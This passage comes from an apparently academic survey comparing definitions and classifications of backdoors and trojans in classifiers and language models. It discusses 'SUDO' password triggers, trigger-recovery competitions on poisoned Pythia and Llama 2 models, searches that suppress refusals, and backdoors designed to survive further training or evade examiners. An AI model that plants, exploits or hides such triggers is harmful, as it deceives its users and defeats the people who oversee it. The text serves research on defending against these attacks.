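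*You Are the Trigger* also cites an attack triggered by fine-tuning the model, whatever the input. The model the attacker releases never misbehaves, but when the victim trains it further, its weights change and the resulting model misbehaves. To express this with a trigger function, T would have to act on the weights Θ instead of on x. The dropout attack needed a similar extension, which made the state of the neurons part of the trigger.

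Kaneko, by contrast, limits the definition to self-contained backdoors, in which the model itself computes V. Kaneko excludes an agent that queries a remote server to check whether an input is a trigger, reasoning that defending such a system means controlling its network connections. The restriction suits the theorem about learning, but as a general definition it would exclude an agent that misbehaves on command whenever the command comes through an external check.

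### Passwords and published rules

A developer could train a model to discuss the synthesis of dangerous chemicals only if the prompt contains a password, give the password to licensed laboratories and announce the arrangement. This has the same form as the "SUDO" backdoor, in which the model refuses unless the prompt contains a particular string. A published rule such as "the model gives drug doses only when the system prompt states that its users are nurses" also has this form, with a sentence in place of the password.

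The formulas accept both cases. The password is t, appending it is g, and the chemical instructions are y*. Kaneko's V is a function that checks for the password. To exclude these cases, a definition has to rely on words outside the formulas, and the choice of word matters:

- "Malicious", as in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, excludes them if the arrangement is benign. It also excludes an owner's harmless watermark.
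- "Attacker", as in *Unreal Thinking*, excludes them if the developer is entitled to set the condition. The definition then needs an account of who is entitled to do so.
- "Hidden", as in *Backdooring Bias*, excludes them because the developer has announced them. It leaves open what has to be hidden, and from whom.

A developer can disclose that a model has a conditional behavior, what the behavior is, what kind of input triggers it, or the exact string that does. In the password arrangement, the developer discloses everything except the string. The password is then a backdoor if "hidden" refers to the trigger, but not if it refers to the behavior. Applying "hidden" to the behavior fits the concerns of someone deciding whether to use the model, who wants to know what the model may do but doesn't need to be able to trigger it. Under this reading, if a developer announces a password-protected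 mode but doesn't mention a second password, only the second password is a backdoor.

Researchers do not always follow that reading. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies GAPERON, a family of publicly released models whose developers trained them with triggers for safety research. The paper calls their behavior a backdoor, although the triggers are harmless and known to the researchers who study them. This usage is reasonable for research on how a network stores a trigger, because the storage does not depend on who knows about the trigger.

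The table applies three of the definitions, read literally, to the cases so far.

| Case | Trained on triggered examples with chosen replies | Redirected under an attacker-controlled condition | Implanted and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" planted by an annotator | Loosely, since he labels answers and does not write them | In | In |
| Year in the system prompt | In | In if the attacker can set the date | In |
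| Events after the training data | In | Doubtful | In |
| Inductive trigger, planted on purpose | Out | In if the attacker can insert it | In |
| Announced password | In | Out if the developer is no attacker | Out if only the behavior must be known |
| Published refusal rule | In | Out | Out |

Unlike a classifier that outputs only labels, a language model can also reveal its secret trigger in the text it generates. Reese and colleagues gave some models triggers such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", paired with one fixed response. When asked to continue a text from the word "mercury", such a model would always write "laboratory thermometer", because it had seen the phrase so often during fine-tuning. Anyone who sampled enough of its text might discover the trigger.

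Everyday phrases attract less attention in a prompt, but Reese and colleagues found that people also use them in innocent prompts and set off the behavior by accident.

### Unintended triggers in two competitions

Two competitions tested whether anyone can recover a planted trigger from a language model. For the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the organizers fine-tuned Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of trigger and target, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", and its target was a system command. Entrants received all 100 targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

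*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) defines an intended trigger as a phrase or pattern that the adversary used when inserting the trojan. An unintended trigger sets off the malicious behavior by accident. The competition scored the two separately. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when the model was given the submitted triggers. The other, recall, measured how closely the submissions resembled the planted triggers. It took each planted trigger's best overlap in words and phrases with any submitted trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged these values.

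The winning team that Maloyan and colleagues report scored 0.987 for output and 0.167 for recall. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a recall of 0.14 for randomly sampled sentences, so the best recall was only 0.027 higher. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, whose team won one track, elicited all 80 targets in their own tests, but they write in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that no participant correctly identified the intended triggers.

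Their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts from some text and repeatedly replaces a token with one that makes the target more probable. If a planted trigger were the best way to get its target, a search that started from it would stay there. In the final 1.4-billion-parameter model, the search stayed at about 33 percent of planted triggers and found better ones near the rest. In an earlier version, which the organizers had trained less carefully against such searches, it stayed at only 5.5 percent.

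These results do not show that the unintended triggers come from the planted ones. Straznickas and colleagues used the same kind of search to make safety-trained models without planted trojans misbehave, and Maloyan and colleagues suggest that language models may have such weaknesses even without an inserted trojan. But planting does seem to have some influence. When Straznickas and colleagues searched for a target's trigger, the search was often much faster if it started from the planted trigger of an unrelated target than from random or ordinary text, and it sometimes took only one to three steps.

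The second competition, in 2024, used "SUDO" backdoors. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, poisoned 25 percent of the safety data for five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, using a different trigger string for each. Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers to every question as harmful as possible. The table shows average scores from an unpoisoned reward model, and lower scores mean more harmful answers. The scores for random strings come from a validation set and the others from the test set.

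| Model | No added string | Five random strings | Planted trigger | Best submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 | −0.50 | −12.02 | −6.98 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.38 | −7.14 | −6.97 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 0.59 | −5.88 | −5.65 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 0.80 | −5.18 | −7.09 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 0.93 | −7.52 | −7.33 |

Here, some entrants did recover planted strings. One found the fourth model's trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly and missed the fifth's by one exclamation mark. The best two teams compared the five models to find the tokens whose internal representations had changed most during training. A defender with only one suspect model can't make this comparison.

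On the fourth model, the winning team's string was more harmful than the planted one and shared no token with it. Rando and colleagues call this the only such case, but their results list another submission for the same model that scored −6.02, also below −5.18. The team had noticed that the fourth model often refused in nearly the same words, and guided its search toward tokens that made this refusal less likely. The string may therefore work by suppressing refusals, independently of "ILoveAppleJuice", as it might on a model without a backdoor. Running it on an identically trained but unpoisoned model would help settle this. Random strings also made the answers to the first model's questions noticeably more harmful, so even a string found by chance can look like a weak trigger.

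As with image classifiers, a definition can cover only the intended trigger or every input that has the same effect. Almost every string found in 2023 counts as a trigger only under the broader definition. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish actual triggers from adversarial strings that behave similarly by perturbing candidate strings and rephrasing the surrounding prompts without changing their meaning.

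Backdoors differ in how many inputs besides the planted trigger activate them, which limits what any such test can assume about exclusivity. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also elicited harmful replies from backdoored models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes two backdoors trained by the same procedure. One, whose trigger contained the term "RFC", had an average success rate of 100 percent and also fired on many similar strings. The other succeeded 79 percent of the time and fired on almost nothing except variants of its own trigger. A defender who tries related phrases has a fair chance of finding the first backdoor but very little chance of finding the second.

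## How definitions shape classifications of attacks

Surveys divide backdoor attacks into types, such as attacks with visible and invisible triggers. These types depend largely on how the survey defines a backdoor. If the definition uses a trigger function T and a target mapping η, a survey can sort attacks by what T does to an image and which labels η assigns. A survey that defines backdoors by a secret key can instead sort them by who can find or copy the backdoor. Attacks that the definition doesn't cover go into a leftover class or are left out.

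### Types based on the trigger function and target mapping

Li, Jiang and colleagues derive their attack types from their minimization, in which an attacker balances errors on clean inputs, failed triggers and detection by a detector D. Most of the types are conditions on part of that formula.

| Types | What separates them | Part of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, invisible | Whether D recognizes a triggered image as malicious | D |
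| Poison-label, clean-label (invisible attacks only) | Whether a poisoned image's label differs from its true one | η |
| Optimized, non-optimized | Whether the attacker chooses among several triggers or uses a given one | T |
| Semantic, non-semantic | Whether the trigger is a meaningful part of the image | T |
| Sample-agnostic, sample-specific | Whether all images get the same trigger | T |
| Digital, physical | Whether real objects play a part in making triggered images | T |
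| All-to-one, all-to-all | Whether all triggered images get the same label | η |
| White-box, black-box | Whether the attacker knows the training set | Training data |

Some attacks are classified in unexpected ways. Li, Jiang and colleagues treat clean-label attacks as a subtype of invisible ones, because images with an invisible trigger can still look mislabeled on inspection. But a clean-label attack can also use an obvious trigger, such as a bright square on pictures of the target class. It is then classified only as visible, with no indication that its labels are correct. "Visible" here depends on D, which checks whether an image looks malicious, so a realistic hat on a cat may count as invisible even though people can see the hat.

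A source-specific backdoor that makes a model label triggered 3s as 8s, but doesn't affect other digits, is also hard to classify. If the classification considers all triggered digits, the backdoor is all-to-all because those digits get different labels, like a backdoor that makes the model label every digit as the next one.

The framework assumes that the attacker poisons training examples. Li, Jiang and colleagues mention that an attacker can also plant a backdoor through transfer learning (adapting a trained network to a new task), by changing the weights directly, or by adding a malicious module, but their formula covers none of these routes. Attacks without poisoned data form a leftover class, which includes both a backdoor triggered by a digital signature that only the key's holder can produce and a crude extra network that anyone can trigger with a yellow sticky note.

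Natural triggers fall outside even the leftover class. Li, Jiang and colleagues define a trigger as a pattern used to generate poisoned samples and activate the backdoor, and a benign model as one trained under benign settings. Under these definitions, an honestly trained network is benign whatever patterns it responds to.

Later papers use similar types. In *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery*, Chang, Gao and colleagues (2024) sort triggers by six properties that closely match six rows of the table, leaving out labels and the attacker's knowledge. They use these properties to specify the attacks their defense targets, whose triggers are digital, all-to-one, the same for every image, handcrafted, unrelated to the image's content, and visible. Among data-poisoning attacks, BadNets fits this description well, but none of the six properties concerns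 how the backdoor got into the network.

### Types based on what the attacker controls

Other classifications use the origin condition and group attacks by how someone planted the backdoor. In their survey, Li, Jiang and colleagues describe three such scenarios alongside their formula. A supplier of training data controls only the data. A platform that trains a network for a user can change the data and the training schedule, but not the architecture, because the user would notice. A supplier of finished models controls everything except how the user runs them. An attack that works in one scenario also works in any scenario that gives the attacker more control. Tampering with random numbers fits the platform scenario, although the survey's table of types doesn't include it.

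Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, distinguish six attack surfaces:

- code poisoning, where the attacker tampers with software that developers build on,
- outsourcing, where a dishonest provider trains the network,
- pretrained models, which a user downloads and adapts,
- data collection from sources the attacker can reach,
- collaborative learning, such as federated learning, and
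- post-deployment, when the network is already in use.

Code poisoning requires the least of the attacker, who does not need to see the training data or the architecture, and it may affect the most victims. An attack's surface does not depend on its trigger. An attack that tampers with random numbers is classified under outsourcing if the trainer draws the numbers and under code poisoning if they come from a compromised library, even though the resulting networks can be identical.

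Gao and colleagues treat universal adversarial patches separately, as attacks on a network after deployment. They call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor because it acts like a backdoor but is an intrinsic property of a clean network. They note that an attacker can choose any trigger, whereas a patch depends on the network, and that a trigger usually succeeds much more often than a patch. The success rate is a weaker criterion than it seemed in 2020, because researchers have since found some natural triggers that work on more than nine in ten images. The attacker's freedom to choose is a better criterion, but someone who has only the finished network may not know whether an attacker chose a pattern or found it.

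Guo and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker controls training fully or partly, and by whether he labels the poisoned images himself or leaves this to the honest trainer. They set aside federated learning and attacks that change the weights after training. An attacker who tampers only with random numbers may have full control, but he has no poisoned images to label. Because the share of poisoned data is then zero, their formula for the backdoored weights becomes the formula for honest training.

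Abbasi and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which the attacker injects the backdoor, the trigger type, the labeling, the way the network represents the backdoor, and the task. The stages are data poisoning, changes to the weights, and inference, when the network is in use. An attack can fall under more than one stage. The input-aware attack appears under both data poisoning and inference because its attacker poisons the training data and later generates a new pattern for each image. But the BadNets attacker also applies his trigger at inference.

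The inference class includes schemes that require no access to training, such as universal perturbations of the images given to a multimodal model. Yet Abbasi and colleagues define a backdoor in their introduction as an association that an adversary implants during training. Their classification is therefore broader than their definition and includes natural triggers, which the definition excludes.

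### The NIST definitions of backdoor and trojan

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems to give the field a common vocabulary. The 2025 edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). Its glossary has no entry for "backdoor" alone, but it defines these terms:

| Term | Definition in the 2025 edition |
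|---|---|
| Backdoor pattern | A "transformation or insertion" that changes an input and sets off behavior chosen by an adversary, where the model has already undergone a backdoor poisoning attack |
| Backdoor poisoning attack | Poisoning that makes a model respond to inputs containing a certain backdoor pattern with "an adversary-selected behaviour" |
| Poisoning attack | An attack in which an adversary interferes with training, for example by inserting malicious data or modifying the training process |
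| Trojan | "a malicious modification to a model that is difficult to detect" and that produces malicious behavior when the attacker gives a signal |

The first two definitions refer to each other, so their requirements come from the words "adversary" and "poisoning". The trojan entry adds that the attack is effective only if the trigger is rare in normal operation, which rules out a date trigger once the date arrives. According to the same entry, "trojan" and "backdoor pattern" may be interchangeable, although a trojan is a change to a model and a backdoor pattern is a change to an input.

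The term "backdoor poisoning" used to be narrower. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) introduced it for one of several ways to create a backdoor, in which an attacker without direct access to the learning system adds a few samples to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues extend poisoning to include interference with the model and the training process, so their definition also covers a dishonest trainer.

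They leave out several cases:

- **Natural triggers.** Nobody poisoned the model. Flaws that cause failures without an adversary are outside the taxonomy's scope, and an attacker who exploits a natural trigger carries out an evasion attack, meaning that he alters inputs to a finished model.
- **Unmodified inputs.** A photograph of a green car contains no transformation or insertion. The closest match is subpopulation poisoning, in which an attacker changes the predictions for all inputs that share certain features. Vassilev and colleagues list it under targeted poisoning.
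- **Harmless watermarks.** A trojan must be malicious, and poisoning requires an adversary.

For language models, the boundary between a backdoor and targeted poisoning appears to depend on who supplies the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues' example of a backdoor is a word that lifts a model's restrictions when someone submits it. In their example of targeted poisoning, a model gives bad summaries when a user's query contains a certain word. Both models respond to a word in the prompt, but in the targeted case the user is the victim.

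Vassilev and colleagues are inconsistent in how they classify attacks that tamper with randomness. They write that backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data, but add that control of the source code can also be enough, and they name the random number generator as something an attacker might modify. They classify a related attack, which manipulates dropout's random choices to lower accuracy on chosen classes, as model poisoning. However, their glossary ties model poisoning to control of the parameters, which an attacker who changes only the generator may not have.

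They also describe the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues as information-theoretically undetectable, which would mean that even an examiner with unlimited computing time could not detect them. This is wrong, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove only that efficient examiners cannot detect them.

### Types based on a secret key

Under Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, attacks can be classified by what an examiner can see and by whether someone who has seen triggered inputs can make new ones. The definition doesn't mention poisoned data or the trigger's appearance. Bogdanov and colleagues also consider how much more the key's holder can do than everyone else.

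| Backdoor | Examiner who can only submit inputs | Examiner who can read the weights | Can others copy it from examples? | Advantage of the key's holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | Can detect it | Can detect it | Yes | None once others know the square |
| Checksum | Cannot | Can | Yes | None over a reader of the weights |
| Signature check | Cannot | Can | No | Only the holder can trigger it |
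| Tampered random features | Cannot | Cannot | Yes | None, if Bogdanov and colleagues are right |

A sticker, a blended picture and a fixed warp differ on several of the survey axes but would mostly belong to the same class here, because someone who compares a few images with their triggered versions can probably copy any of these triggers. The last three rows of the table differ from one another in ways the survey axes don't measure.

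Goldwasser and colleagues also consider persistence, meaning whether a backdoor survives if the user trains the network further. They prove that one can convert any network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent doesn't change. Gradient descent moves each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight alone would affect the loss, so if the network corrects for a change in any single weight, no weight moves. For example, if a network stores three copies of a weight and uses the middle value, changing one copy slightly doesn't affect the value it uses.

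Persistence of this kind protects the backdoor, but it also prevents the user from improving the network, which might make her suspicious. Persistence is separate from undetectability. Goldwasser and colleagues show that most natural versions of the signature backdoor persist, and leave open how far the random-feature backdoor can persist.

### What "black-box" describes

Goldwasser and colleagues warn in a footnote that "black-box" and "white-box" in their paper describe the power of the user who looks for a backdoor, although the terms perhaps more typically describe the power of the attacker. The surveys use both meanings.

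| Source | Whom "black-box" describes | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Jiang and colleagues | Attacker | He does not know the training set |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Attacker | He knows little or nothing about the system, though he may be able to query it |
| Guo and colleagues | Defender | She cannot see the model's internal information |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Defender | She can only query the model |
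| Goldwasser and colleagues | Examiner | She can only query the model |

The same attack can get different labels under different definitions. Suppose an attacker adds the signature check to a finished network without ever seeing the training data. Under Li, Jiang and colleagues' criterion, this is a black-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues would call it gray-box, their term for cases between black-box and white-box, such as when an attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues would classify the backdoor as black-box undetectable but not white-box undetectable.

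Threat rankings also reverse between the two senses of "white-box" and "black-box." A white-box attack in the surveys' sense requires more of the attacker than a black-box one, so fewer people can carry it out. White-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee for the attacker than black-box undetectability, because the backdoor stays hidden from an examiner who sees more. A claim that a defense "works in the black-box setting" is therefore unclear unless readers know whether the attacker or the examiner is limited to queries.

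### Three attacks in six classifications

The table places three attacks in each classification. In the first attack, a trainer tampers only with the random numbers for a network's random features. In the second, a network labels unmodified photographs of green cars as birds because an attacker trained it to. In the third, someone searches an honestly trained network and finds a patch that sends most images to one class.

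| Classification | Tampered random numbers | Green cars | Natural trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Jiang and colleagues | Leftover class, since no data are poisoned | Semantic | Out, since the model is benign |
| Guo and colleagues | Full control, but no label type | Corrupted labels if planted through data; out if planted in federated learning | Out |
| Gao and colleagues | Outsourcing or code poisoning | Data collection or collaborative learning | Out, but a "ghost" backdoor |
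| Abbasi and colleagues | No clear injection stage, since changes to the weights come after training | Semantic trigger, changed labels | Out by the definition, in by the inference class |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Poisoning through control of the source code | Closest to targeted poisoning | Evasion attack |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | White-box undetectable and easy to copy | Out, since nobody alters the input | In, if a key may be a copy of the network |

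The green cars fit easily into classifications that list kinds of trigger, and the tampered random numbers fit into those that list points of access. Only Goldwasser and colleagues describe the random numbers in a way that distinguishes them from other dishonest training. The natural trigger fits poorly in most rows because those rows classify attacks on training, and a natural trigger arises without one.

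### Verdicts on the hard cases

The last table shows how nine definitions, read literally, classify four hard cases. "In" means the case is a backdoor under that definition. Several definitions cover only classifiers and so do not apply to language models.

| Definition | Natural patch in an honest classifier | Adversarial change computed for one image | Owner's watermark of 100 abstract images | Language model trained to refuse dangerous requests |
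|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger function and target mapping, unrestricted | In: T pastes the patch | In: T may search for a new change each time | In only if T replaces the whole image | In by the formula: a refusal is the chosen reply |
| Stamp of fixed size (Pham and Sun) | In if it is small and reliable enough | Out: one stamp must work on most images | Out: no single stamp produces the images | No verdict: it covers classifiers |
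| Trigger set with wrong labels (Adi and colleagues) | Out: nobody chose the set before training | Out: the search comes after training | In: the owner chose the images and labels first | In only if the requests have no correct reply |
| Altered training set (Khaddaj and colleagues) | In: the attacker may alter no data at all | Doubtful: he fixes the change before training | In if the images replace ordinary examples | No verdict: the margin compares class labels |
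| Key and two algorithms (Goldwasser and colleagues) | In if γ allows a change of that size | In: Activate can run the search | Out: a small change does not yield an abstract image | No verdict: the output is a class or a number |
| Key that gives an advantage (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Out: anyone with the weights can search for it | Out: anyone with the weights can compute it | Out: it produces chosen labels, and the definition requires collisions | Out: the rule has no key |
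| Game with an original function (Christiano and colleagues) | Out: the original function has the same weakness | Out: the original function makes the same error | In only if the data distribution includes the images | Depends on whether the original is the model before safety training |
| Verifier and chosen reply (Kaneko) | Out: nobody specified the output | Out: nobody trained in a rule | In for the images of one class at a time | In: a verifier can recognize such requests |
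| NIST glossary (Vassilev and colleagues) | Out: nobody poisoned the model | Out: it is an evasion attack | Out: the owner is not an adversary | Out: the developer is not an adversary |
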